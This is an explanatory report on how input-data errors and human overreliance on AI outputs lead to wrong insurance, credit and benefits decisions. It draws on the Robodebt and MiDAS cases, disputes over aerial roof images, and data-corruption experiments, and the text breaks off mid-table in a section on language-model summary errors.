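# Overreliance on AI and input data quality in underwriting, claims and similar decisions

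## How does an AI output become a decision about a customer?

In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to cover someone, at what price and on what terms. In claims handling, it decides what to pay after a loss. Many insurers now use artificial intelligence (AI) in both. The software reads documents and photographs, scores risks, sorts cases, and recommends or makes decisions. Lenders, employers and public agencies use similar systems to assess borrowers, job applicants and people who claim benefits.

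An AI system may receive wrong information about a customer, and the employee who is supposed to check its output may accept it anyway. Either fault does less damage alone, because a careful employee can catch a bad record, and a correct output does no harm even if nobody checks it carefully. When both occur, the customer receives a wrong decision that an employee has approved.

On 13 August 2026 Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, described three kinds of AI to a working group of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state regulators coordinate. According to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), predictive AI uses data to score, rank, classify or flag something, such as the risk that a house will produce a claim. Generative AI creates new content, such as a summary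 of a medical file, and can sound confident when it is wrong. Agentic AI works through several steps toward a goal and may look things up, update a system or move a case forward. One file can pass through all three. For example, a generative tool pulls a roof's age from an inspection report, a predictive model scores the house, and an agentic system orders a missing document.

### One application from start to finish

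Suppose Anna, who replaced her roof two years ago, applies for homeowners insurance. Anna and her scores are invented, but her application goes through an ordinary process.

The process begins with data capture, when Anna or an agent acting for her enters the address, the construction year, the age of the roof and any past claims. She may mistype a number or misunderstand a question, the agent may guess, or a language model may take the wrong figure from an attached report. Anna is the most likely to notice an error because she knows the house, but she needs to see the stored answers before she submits them.

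The insurer then uses her name and address to fetch outside records. Gaffney (2023), in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, summarised for NAIC what 194 home insurers had told ten states. Their underwriting models drew most often on roof data, consumer or other scores, defects that software had found in images, and demographic data. This data came from both the insurers' own files and outside suppliers. Outside records can introduce new errors. The aerial photograph may predate Anna's new roof, the supplier may match her address to the neighbour's house, or a stranger's claim may appear in her history. In her case the photograph predates the new roof, and the supplier reports that her roof is 22 years old.

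Only the insurer now holds both Anna's answer of two years and the supplier's figure of 22, so it has an easy chance to catch the error by comparing them. One use of AI in home underwriting is the "verification of policy characteristics". *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) gives the survey's definition, in which the system evaluates whether the applicant's statements are accurate and supported by other data, or are likely to be true. But the comparison can go wrong if the software uses the supplier's record as the benchmark, because it will then treat Anna's correct answer as suspect.

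Next, the model turns the facts into a score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores for riskier houses, and Anna gets 81 when a two-year-old roof would have given her 46. The model has calculated correctly, but the score is wrong for her house, and nobody can tell this from the number. A simple range check would reject a roof age of 220 years but accept 22, which is an ordinary age for a roof. Staff who monitor the model won't notice the error either, because they watch averages over thousands of cases, which one stale photograph barely changes.

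The next step is routing, the automatic choice of which cases go to a person. This insurer accepts houses that score below 50, declines those above 90 and refers the rest, so Anna's file goes to an underwriter. Another applicant's roof really is 22 years old, but the supplier's record shows a new one. That house scores below 50 and gets a policy without human review, which insurers call straight-through processing. Routing depends on the same facts that may be wrong, so an error that makes a house look safe can also keep the file from the people who might have caught it. Only someone who later samples the accepted cases could notice the error.

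The underwriter who opens Anna's file is the reviewer, the person who checks an AI output before or after it takes effect. The screen shows a score of 81 and a recommendation to decline. The underwriter can easily see the conflict if the screen also shows Anna's own answer and the date of the photograph, but even a conscientious underwriter cannot find it if the screen shows only the score. Imsirovic similarly asked, about tools whose output matters to the customer, whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question the result.

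The insurer then sends Anna its decision, either a refusal or an offer at some price. If the letter gives the age of the roof as the reason, she can spot the mistake at once, but a high premium with no explanation looks to her like the normal price.

If Anna appeals, she does the checking herself, and she can dispute only what she knows about. Gaffney reported that fewer than 10% of the home insurers told consumers more than the law required about what data they used and why. The survey also asked whether customers could challenge or correct their data outside the procedures of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on consumer reports. Many insurers didn't answer. Of those that did, 60% said yes for rating and underwriting, but the share among all insurers may well be lower. Appeals also reveal only errors that hurt the applicant. The owner of the old roof that passed as new has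 no reason to complain, so that mistake may stay hidden until the roof leaks.

### Names for what went wrong

The supplier's 22 years is an input error: a wrong, missing, outdated or misattributed fact in the input data. Input data are the facts about one case that the system receives when it produces an output. Training data are the past cases from which developers built the model. Flaws in training data tend to skew outputs for whole groups of people, and testers can look for them by comparing results across many cases. An input error can spoil a single case in a model that is otherwise sound, and someone has to find it in that case. (A supplier that mislabels a whole street can of course spoil many cases at once.)

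Drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when the cases a model scores come to differ from those in its training data, for instance after a new roofing material becomes common. The score can then be inaccurate even if every fact on the form is correct.

If the underwriter follows the recommendation and declines Anna, that is overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting an output that is right, as an underwriter would have done by dismissing the recommendation if the photograph had been current and the roof really old. Neither term explains why the mistake happened. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated output over other evidence or one's own judgement. An underwriter who saw Anna's answer and the date of the photograph but still followed the score may have shown this bias. An underwriter who saw only the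 score also overrelied on it, but the fault was in the screen, which did not show the other evidence.

Researchers also separate two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong automated advice, as when the underwriter declines Anna. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. An underwriter makes this error if they glance at the other applicant's file, see no warning and move on without looking at the roof.

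### Support, augment, automate

A reviewer's opportunity to make either error depends on what the system provides. NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, sorts systems on this basis into three categories in a 2026 draft of its questions for insurance examiners. Supporting systems provide information but suggest no decision or action, augmenting systems suggest an answer or advise the person who decides, and automating systems work without human intervention. In Anna's case, a supporting system would display the photograph and an estimated roof age, an augmenting system would add "decline", and an automating system would send the refusal.

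The draft counts augmenting and automating systems as having direct consumer impact if their output can create a final outcome for a consumer, such as a premium or a denied claim. Supporting systems fall outside that definition. This is a reasonable way to decide where examiners should look first, but it classifies systems by their design, not by how people use them. If a supporting system wrongly lists Anna's roof as 22 years old, an underwriter who always declines roofs over 20 will turn her away, even though the software made no recommendation.

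In Gaffney's summary, automation was already common among home insurers that used underwriting models. About half of the models automated the decision, a third supported a human decision and a sixth augmented one. These are shares of models, not applications, so we cannot tell from them how many customers received a decision that no person had seen. In claims, by contrast, more than 60% of the models that sorted claims augmented a human decision, and more than 60% of those that estimated losses from images only supported one.

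### How widely insurers use AI

The NAIC surveyed insurers in four lines of insurance between 2021 and 2025, and Cole and colleagues compared the results. Their percentages include insurers that only planned to use AI or were exploring it.

| Line of insurance | Survey year | Insurers answering | Any use, plan or exploration | In claims | In underwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | 2021 | 193 | 88% | 80% | 31% |
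| Homeowners | 2023 | 194 | 70% | 60% | 62% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | – | – |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 84% | 54% | – |

The rows are not directly comparable because the life and health surveys counted generalized linear models, a standard statistical technique in insurance pricing, while the car and home surveys left them out. The car figures also predate the spread of generative AI. For life underwriting, Cole and colleagues list 121 insurers, which cannot be right if only 94 reported any interest in AI. The sources also give different health totals. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, counted 86 of the 93 insurers, or 92%, while Cole and colleagues list 78.

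Current use is lower than these totals. Gaffney reported that 54% of home insurers used AI in claims, 47% in underwriting, 42% in fraud detection and 35% in rating. In claims, the most common tasks were triage and subrogation (recovering money from whoever caused the loss), with 44 companies using AI for each. Only two companies used it to set the settlement amount. In underwriting, insurers mostly used AI to verify what applicants had stated and to deny applications, either automatically or by informing a person's decision. Health insurers seem warier of using AI for denials. Of the 76 that sold individual major medical plans, Humphreys counted 52 that used or were considering AI to approve requests for treatment in advance, and 9 that used or were considering it to deny them.

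In April 2026, AM Best surveyed more than 150 insurers and managing general agents (firms that underwrite on an insurer's behalf). It found that 41% were actively using AI across core business areas, and that data readiness was among the largest obstacles. Live use was highest in IT and developer productivity, at 38%, followed by administration and operations at 27%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Most Insurers Expect AI to Transform Their Business*.

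That August, Imsirovic similarly told regulators that agentic AI was less widespread than generative AI and mostly in pilots, typically for low-stakes jobs such as answering common questions or helping with research. But PYMNTS reported that the insurer Allianz Partners had used agentic AI to cut claims processing from days to minutes, with people still making the decisions. Imsirovic said insurers mostly used AI in underwriting to turn unstructured material into structured data, and in claims to write summaries for adjusters. Companies typically told him that they did not use AI for underwriting, or that they monitored it if they did. Their most consistent answer on governance was that a human was in the loop.

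That answer calls for some caution because Imsirovic said it came mostly from conversations. AM Best has no official process for collecting such data, and he had seen little documentation. The home insurers who reported half their underwriting models as automated provide firmer evidence because they were answering a formal survey under the states' examination powers, although their answers are three years old and cover only one line of business.

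A company can also mislead people by truthfully saying that it does not use AI for underwriting. An AI tool that turns an inspection report into structured data makes no underwriting decision, but it produces the input data that the next model or person uses to make one.

### An insurer for the arithmetic

Later calculations use an invented property insurer that receives 10,000 applications a month. Of these, 400 contain an input error that makes the AI output wrong about whether to accept the customer, or about the price or terms. The other 9,600 may contain harmless errors, such as a misspelt street, but their outputs are right. The 4% rate keeps the arithmetic simple and is not an estimate of how often such errors occur at real insurers.

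An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the AI output. Suppose the insurer's reviewers look at all 10,000 outputs and correct 100 of the 400 wrong ones. Their catch rate, the share of wrong outputs they correct, is 25%. Suppose they also change 300 outputs that were right. These changes are false overrides. The reviewers have then changed 400 outputs in all, so their override rate, the share of reviewed outputs they change, is 4%.

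The insurer made 600 wrong decisions that month, compared with the 400 it would have made without review. Reviewers let 300 wrong outputs through and added 300 wrong decisions of their own. A manager who knew that 4% of applications were faulty, and saw that reviewers changed 4% of outputs, might still conclude that the review was working.

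## Which failures in input data matter most?

That arithmetic counts the invented insurer's 400 wrong outputs a month equally, but the faults behind them can differ greatly. One fault may be a stranger's claim recorded in a single applicant's history, which spoils one decision. Another may be a broken data feed that spoils hundreds of decisions a day until somebody notices. An insurer that cannot look for every fault at once has to compare them, and it helps to ask how many decisions each one affects, how badly it harms each person, how long it goes unnoticed, and whether a reviewer could see it in the file.

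The answers multiply. Suppose a fault produces *n* wrong outputs a day for *d* days, each costs a customer *h* on average, and reviewers correct a share *c* of them. The harm that remains is

*n* × *d* × *h* × (1 − *c*)

A loose name-matching rule that corrupts one application a week produces 52 wrong outputs in a year, while a failed feed that corrupts 100 a day produces 1,400 in two weeks. The feed would do about 27 times as much harm if *h* and *c* were the same for both faults, but they seldom are. Wrongly refusing a family a home does more harm than overcharging a hundred customers $10 each. Reviewers can correct a wrong value only if they see something that contradicts it, so *c* depends on the kind of fault as well as on the reviewers.

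*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) lists 35 types of error in database tables and sorts them into missing, incorrect and redundant data. That grouping suits engineers who have to write a check for each type, but asking how the wrong value reached the model is more useful for comparing harm.

### A record that belongs to someone else

Companies that trade data about people rarely share one reliable identifier, so their software links records by comparing names, birth dates and addresses. Strict matching rules miss true matches when someone has moved or changed their name, while loose rules add strangers' records to a person's file.

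In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer refused because his credit report showed a match with a US government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion, the credit bureau that supplied the report, had compared only first and last names. The class action that reached the Supreme Court, *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), covered 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses.

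Landlords buy similar reports on prospective tenants. In 2018 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, alleged that the screening company RealPage had matched applicants to criminal records using criteria so loose that a similar name could be enough. RealPage paid $3 million to settle.

The FTC's 2012 study of credit report accuracy gives a rough idea of how common errors in credit files were, though it is old and counted errors of every kind. About 1,000 consumers reviewed their own reports with expert help. One in four found an error that might affect their credit score, and about one in twenty gained more than 25 points on at least one report after disputing errors. Nobody has published a comparable study of the property and claims records that insurers buy.

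A file can also be accurate but contain too little information. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (Maurino, 2025) summarises work by the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, who found that common credit scores predicted default 7–9% less well for minority and low-income borrowers. They traced most of the gap to sparse credit histories, not the scoring method. Better matching would not help these borrowers, because the missing history does not exist anywhere.

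A mismatched record usually affects few people at a time but can deprive each of them of a home, a loan or a job. The error can also recur, because the same supplier may sell the record to the next landlord. But a reviewer has a fair chance of catching it, often just by comparing the applicant's birth date or middle name with the record. The applicant will recognise the mistake at once if shown the record.

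### Estimates and old facts that pass for current ones

Input data can also be out of date, as it was for Anna's roof, even though the photograph was of the right house and the software may have read it correctly. Software infers how old or worn a roof is from the colour and texture in an aerial photograph. If the insurer's database then stores "poor condition" in the same kind of field as the construction year, nobody who uses the data later can tell which entry is an inference and which is a fact.

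In 2024 the Pennsylvania Insurance Department looked into aerial images that insurers had used to drop homeowners. According to its *Shapiro Administration Urges Insurers to Properly Use Aerial Imagery*, the images often showed only discolouration, streaks or other cosmetic marks, which should not be the sole reason to end a policy. The state's insurance commissioner said some of the images "barely identify the structure of the home" (Insurance Journal, 2024).

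Reporters from the *San Francisco Standard* spoke with more than 25 homeowners who had received non-renewal notices. They found that insurers across the Bay Area were citing roof damage that did not exist, often based on low-resolution pictures. In one San Francisco case, an insurer cited mould and algae, but a roofing inspector then found nothing wrong with the roof. The consumer group United Policyholders republished both accounts.

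These cases show that the fault occurs, but not how often. Owners whose roofs really are failing have less reason to call a reporter, and nobody outside the insurers knows how many aerial assessments were right. The disputes are common enough to have led to legislation. In May 2026, NCOIL, an organisation of state legislators who work on insurance, had a model act on aerial images in personal property insurance (NCOIL, 2026). According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, insurers had in many cases denied policyholders access to the photographs behind a non-renewal.

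Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake on a far larger scale. It used a fixed calculation, with no machine learning, to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims* describes how the system compared the income people reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system sent a debt notice without human oversight.

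The error came from converting annual income into fortnightly income. Suppose Ben has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. He then finds a job and earns A$2,000 in each of the remaining 13. His tax return correctly shows A$26,000. Income averaging divides this by 26 and assigns him A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which he earned nothing, so he appears to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits. Ben and the tax office supplied correct figures, but the government calculated a false one from them and treated it as evidence.

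The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,300 each, according to Mortgage Business. The government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). RNZ (2025) reported that a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found that the scheme had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused several suicides. It also reported that a new settlement brought total repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion.

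The commission's final report, whose preface the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprinted, called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology", so the fault was not hard to see. *The New Daily* also reported evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. A business measuring *d* should therefore count the time until someone fixes the fault, which may be years after someone first notices it.

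### Gaps that look like answers

When the supplier has no record of a house, some systems leave the roof age field empty, and others fill it with a stand-in. Bhadauria and colleagues call these stand-ins disguised missing values and give "Unknown" and -99 as examples. An age of -99 is clearly wrong, but if the stand-in is zero, the roof looks new, and a model that associates new roofs with lower risk will score the house as safe.

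The same thing can happen to thousands of records at once. To assemble a customer's file, software joins several tables by matching an identifier, such as a policy number. If the number gains a leading zero in one table but not in another, the join finds no match. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines such a failure at a music streaming service, whose model predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how often they listen. After a failed join, the software records zero activity for people who still listen every day, which looks on a dashboard like customers losing interest.

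If customers have really disengaged, retraining the model may be justified, but a failed join needs to be repaired. Leest and colleagues tested how guessing the wrong explanation affects estimates of the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, made without using the true outcomes. One standard method assumes that the customers have changed, and its estimate was off by 0.01 when they had. When the researchers instead set activity to zero for a random half of the records, the estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 from assuming that nothing had happened.

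The invented insurer receives about 330 applications a day. If a failed join gives half of them a roof age of zero, within two weeks the insurer's records will show new roofs on about 2,300 houses. The error does no harm where the roof is recent. Many of the houses with old roofs will pass without review, like the old roof that passed as new in the earlier example, and the claims may take years to arrive. If the failed join filled in 99 instead, the insurer would refuse good customers, and they would complain within days.

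Kevin Gaut, technology chief at the insurance software company INSTANDA, thinks that missing or outdated building details can cause pricing errors that go unnoticed for weeks or months (Gaut, 2026, *What Risk Managers Should Know About Data Integrity to Reduce AI Risks*). He cites no incident, and his company sells software meant to prevent such errors, but the estimate is plausible because an incorrect price can look normal.

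### A changed unit, code or feed

A value can be present and correctly recorded but no longer mean what it meant when developers built the model. If a supplier switches from square metres to square feet, a house of 150 appears as one of 1,615, a jump large enough to attract attention. A reused code is harder to notice. If code 3 used to stand for tile roofs and now stands for wooden shingles, every record still holds a valid code, but the model keeps giving the favourable score for tile to houses that burn more easily.

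In the spring of 2022, a coding error during a technology change at Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, made some of the figures behind its credit scores wrong for about three weeks. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 consumers saw their score move by 25 points or more. A shift of 25 points can put a borrower into a more expensive loan or make no difference, depending on how close their score was to a lender's cut-off.

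A loan officer looking at one of these scores had no way to know it was wrong, because a score of 655 looks as plausible as one of 680. Someone monitoring all the scores together would have had a better chance, because a sudden fault abruptly shifts the averages on the day it begins. Insurers can test for such shifts daily. That is the main reason a changed data feed may be caught quickly, even though it can damage more files in a morning than bad name-matching does in a year.

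### A model aimed at the wrong thing

Developers train a model to predict a recorded outcome, called the target. Often the outcome they care about is not in any database, so they choose a stand-in. If the stand-in differs from that outcome, the model can be wrong about a customer even when the input data are perfect.

In the best-known case, from health care, many US hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Its developers wanted to find the patients in greatest need, but trained it to predict who would cost the most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with patients' actual health. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on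 Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Strictly, this is a fault in the training data, not the input data, so checking input data will not find it. It belongs in the comparison because it also gives the customer a wrong output that looks ordinary. Insurers face similar choices about what to train a model to predict. A fraud model trained on claims that investigators referred in the past partly learns whom they suspected, and a model trained on past claim denials learns to repeat any mistaken ones.

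Using cost as a proxy for medical need affects every output the model produces, and a reviewer cannot see the fault in any single file because the patient's cost prediction may be accurate. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem only because they had medical records showing how sick the patients were.

### Customers unlike those in the training data

Drift comes in two forms, and they do different amounts of damage. If X is the input data and Y is the outcome, the mix of cases, P(X), may change, as when an insurer that has mostly covered new suburbs starts selling policies in an old town. The link between facts and outcomes, P(Y|X), may also change, as when a new hail pattern makes roofs that once lasted twenty years leak after ten. A model that has learned from enough old houses can still score each one correctly if only the mix has changed, but if the link changes, the relationship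 it learned no longer holds.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five sets of tabular data, the format insurers also use, across 86,000 model configurations. Changes in the link between inputs and outcomes were the most prevalent. A follow-up, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), tested 7,650 shifts between places in three datasets on income, mobility and public health coverage. It attributes the prevalence of such changes in tabular data to missing variables and hidden causes. For example, two towns can have identical roof records but different losses because only one gets hail and the data doesn't record hail. If that explanation is right, some drift is an input problem, because the model lacks a variable that starts to matter when the customer base shifts.

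Both studies are now old, and neither used insurance data. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) used claims mostly from patients in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It tested, for each year from 2015 to 2020, whether a model built on older data was still the best available for predicting 242 outcomes, such as new diagnoses and abnormal laboratory results. The older model was no longer the best for the insured population as a whole in 9.7% of the 1,010 tests, but it was no longer the best for at least one subgroup in 93% of them. An insurer that monitors only overall accuracy could miss most of these subgroup problems.

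Drift doesn't always do harm, though. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) trained a fraud detection model on data from one period and tested it on later ones. The input data shifted and the share of fraud changed moderately, but the model's performance showed no statistically significant drop. Leest and colleagues also report that the drift measures engineers watch correlate only weakly with loss of accuracy.

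Drift can persist because lenders and insurers learn outcomes late. A lender learns months after making a loan whether the borrower defaults, and a home insurer may wait years for a roof to fail. Meanwhile, the harm to each customer is usually a somewhat wrong price, and a reviewer who opens one file sees nothing wrong.

### Several failures at once in Michigan

Real systems can have more than one of these faults. In *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who built AI for high-stakes uses in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Of the 53, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", the paper's term for a chain of events in which an early data problem compounds and causes harm later, often far from where it began. They blamed, among other things, incentives that rewarded work on models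 over work on data. The interviewees were not a random sample of developers, and the 92% figure does not measure how many systems fail, but it suggests that cascades were familiar to people doing this work.

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who qualified for benefits and who had committed fraud. According to Government Technology, the agency used it to settle many fraud cases with no human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, including some that dated back to 2007.

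Those decisions involved at least three faults. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. The agency later found that some of the wages had not been earned in the weeks people claimed for. Robodebt made the same error with different time periods. MiDAS also treated a discrepancy as proof of intent. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Staff were also working with records converted from an older system. A September 2014 consultant's report, quoted in *Government Technology*, listed converted data among the reasons old cases were harder to handle. The report does not establish how many false accusations the conversion caused.

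The figure people usually quote, 93%, comes from a first review that covered only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes the fuller final review, which covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

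| How the agency had decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The difference between 85% and 44% may overstate or understate the value of human review, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. The cases they received may have been stronger or weaker to begin with. The table does show that many findings were still wrong when a person was involved.

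Innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, FOX 17 (2016) reported, and the state used aggressive collection methods, according to Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017). The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. FOX 17 also covered a state audit, which found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them. Someone who did not know that the accusation rested on wages for a particular week had no reason to produce a payslip for that week.

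### What happens when researchers damage data on purpose

Scandals show how bad a data fault can get, but researchers can't use them to isolate the effect of each kind. Instead, they take a clean dataset, damage it by a known amount and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

In the broadest such experiment, Mohammed, Budach and colleagues tested 19 algorithms (*The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data*, 2025). A 2022 version of the paper, with the same title and 15 algorithms, reports the results in detail. The researchers used nine real-world datasets, including 1,000 German loans from the 1970s and 1,460 house sales in Iowa. They damaged the training data, the test data or both in steps of roughly 10%, and repeated each test five times. Damage in the test data only corresponds to input errors, because a model trained on good examples is then given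 a bad file.

Missing values did the most harm in that setting. The researchers replaced them with a placeholder that was not in the models' training data, and accuracy fell quickly. With enough gaps, the classification models did worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer. Gaps in the training data did far less harm, and fewer than 40% missing values made no significant difference. Models trained on incomplete data also performed better on incomplete files. So an insurer whose supplier sometimes has no roof age is better off if its model was trained on some records without one.

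Wrong values in the test data did less damage. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the quality of the values dropped, and linear models lost about 10% of their F1 score when the researchers halved that quality. Exact duplicates hardly mattered except in small datasets. Inconsistent labels, such as two spellings of the same category, had little effect on sorting people into classes but more on predicting amounts, especially when the model had not seen a spelling before. That could be a problem for insurers that use linear models to set prices.

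Two later experiments by one researcher corrupted only training data. Maurino's 2025 study used about 28,600 loan records and common types of model, and corrupted 30% or 50% of the data. Swapping labels, so that some borrowers who had repaid appeared as defaulters and vice versa, made every model perform worse. The best model's F1 score fell from 0.83 to 0.62 at 30% corruption and to 0.24 at 50%. Strangely, missing values and duplicates improved most of the models. That result deserves caution because the study used one dataset and left every model on its default settings. One model also scored only 0.16 on clean data, so its score had little room to fall.

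*Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile* (Maurino, 2026) is the larger successor. It covers 728 combinations of error, damaged column and model on records of 12,330 online shopping sessions, with up to 80% of the training data corrupted. Performance changed by more than 5% on average, and to a statistically significant degree, in only 44 combinations (6%), and a single type of model accounted for 34 of them. It may often be true that most errors in training data are harmless, since a model that learns from thousands of rows can absorb a good deal of random noise. That doesn't apply to an error in Anna's file, which has only one roof age, and both of Maurino's experiments used clean test data, so they didn't measure the effect of such errors.

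The distinction between training data and live data is less clear in newer models. A tabular foundation model is trained once on millions of artificial tables, then receives a business's labelled examples together with the new case and predicts the answer directly. Papastergios and Gounaris (2025), in *Out in the Wild*, ran more than 10,000 experiments on one such model, TabPFN, with 67 datasets. They removed values, multiplied numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000 as a unit error would, and swapped categories. These errors changed how the model represented clean records as well as corrupted ones. Errors in other customers' rows could therefore affect a customer whose own file is correct. The researchers measured these internal representations, not final decisions, so it is unknown how much anyone's score would change.

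*TabICLv2* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for wrong labels in another foundation model. When its developers replaced up to half of the training labels in six datasets with random ones, the model tended to lose less accuracy than the tree-based models now common in industry.

These experiments all have two limits. The researchers mostly scattered errors at random, whereas real faults tend to cluster in one supplier, one street or one kind of customer and push every result there in the same direction. The researchers also measured average accuracy. If a bad match gives ten of the invented insurer's 10,000 applicants a stranger's record, accuracy falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Researchers using this measure would not count the fault as important, even though those ten people may lose their cover.

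### A ranking

The table lists the failures in the order an insurer might look for them. Each entry describes a typical bad case rather than the worst possible one.

| Rank | Failure | Decisions one fault touches | Harm to each person | Likely time before a fix | Could a reviewer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Estimate or old value treated as a current fact | Every case under the same rule | High | Years | Yes, with the date or the original evidence |
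| 2 | Model trained on the wrong target | Every output | Moderate, and often concentrated in one group | Years | No |
| 3 | Gap stored as zero or a default | Every case the failed source should have covered | Varies widely | Weeks to months | Rarely, if the value is plausible |
| 4 | Changed unit, code or feed | Thousands at once | Low to moderate | Days to weeks | Only if the value is absurd |
| 5 | Record of the wrong person or property | One or a few | Very high | Until the customer complains | Yes, with a birth date or full address |
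| 6 | Drift | Many, gradually | Usually low | Months | No |
| 7 | Duplicate training rows, inconsistent spelling | Many | Usually slight | Often indefinite | Sometimes |

The evidence is strongest for the top-ranked failure. Robodebt and MiDAS each turned a total for a longer period into a claim about a shorter one, and together they harmed hundreds of thousands of people. The aerial image disputes suggest that home insurers are exposed to a milder form of the same fault. A wrong target ranks second because it affects every customer and reviewers can't detect it by checking individual cases. Gaps rank above changed feeds mainly because a false zero can look normal and prompt no complaints, and because missing values were the most damaging fault in live data in the experiment by Mohammed and colleagues.

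The order of the middle ranks is largely a matter of judgement. Wrong-person records rank fifth because each affects few people, but a business most concerned with avoiding ruinous harm to individuals could reasonably rank them first. Drift could rank several places higher for an insurer expanding into new regions, or in a state where the weather is changing quickly. Duplicates rank last because of experiments on duplicate training rows, but a duplicate claim in one customer's history belongs with the wrong-person records because it makes that customer look twice as risky.

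The evidence also covers public agencies better than insurers. Robodebt and MiDAS are public knowledge because auditors, courts and a royal commission could examine the agencies' files. Insurers publish almost nothing about their own data errors, including how many files contain one, how long a typical error lasts and how many customers it affects. Their worst failures may resemble the public ones or be much smaller, and an insurer that counted its own errors would have good reason to change the ranking given here.

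## What goes wrong when language models read the documents?

Anna's wrong roof age came from a supplier's database, but much of what insurers know about a customer is in documents such as inspection reports, medical records and claims adjusters' notes. When large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, turn these documents into database fields or summaries, any fact they get wrong becomes an input error in the next step, where it looks like ordinary data.

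### From a page to a field

In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype they built for claims with many medical records, such as workplace injury claims. In the first stage, a language model reads each document without seeing the rest of the file and extracts details such as the type of injury and the costs so far. For each detail, it must cite its evidence and give a confidence score from 0 to 1. The second stage combines these details into variables for the whole claim, such as the severity of the injury and the risk of a lawsuit.

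Documents in one file often disagree, so the second stage gives each document type a weight. A settlement note gets 1.0, a doctor's letter 0.95, an adjuster's first note 0.70 and a phone transcript 0.45. The system multiplies the weight by the confidence score and by factors for the document's age and relevance. Suppose a claimant says on the phone that she first hurt her back at home, but her doctor's letter wrongly says the injury began with an accident at work. If the model is 0.9 confident in both readings and the other factors are both 1, the letter scores about 0.86 and the phone call 0.41, so the system chooses the wrong version. The weights are sensible for most files, but they can lead the system to report a single value when the disagreement is worth investigating.

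The prototype restricts many answers to a fixed list and checks that related costs add up. Lieberthal and colleagues acknowledge that such checks cannot fully prevent "coherent-but-incorrect extractions". If the model reads $12,000 as $21,000 and uses the wrong figure in the total, the costs still add up.

Two pharmacists scored the prototype's output on 20 synthetic claims and gave it averages of 4.01 and 4.22 out of 5. Values with a confidence score above 0.85 agreed with the experts more than 95% of the time, and those between 0.70 and 0.85 about 85% of the time. An insurer that accepted everything above the default cut-off of 0.7 would therefore include values from the lower band, about one in seven of which an expert would dispute. Results would probably be worse on real files, because language models wrote the test documents, which had none of the bad scans and odd abbreviations found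 in real medical records.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose Carla hurt her back at work on 12 February. Her doctor's letter records a pain score of 7 out of 10, a fall at home in January, and her brother's back surgery in 2019. A model that summarises the letter could make four different errors.

| Error | What the summary contains | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread value | A pain score of 1 | Compare the number with the letter |
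| Omitted fact | Nothing about the fall in January | Read the whole letter |
| Invented fact | A scan that confirmed a slipped disc | Look for a scan in the letter |
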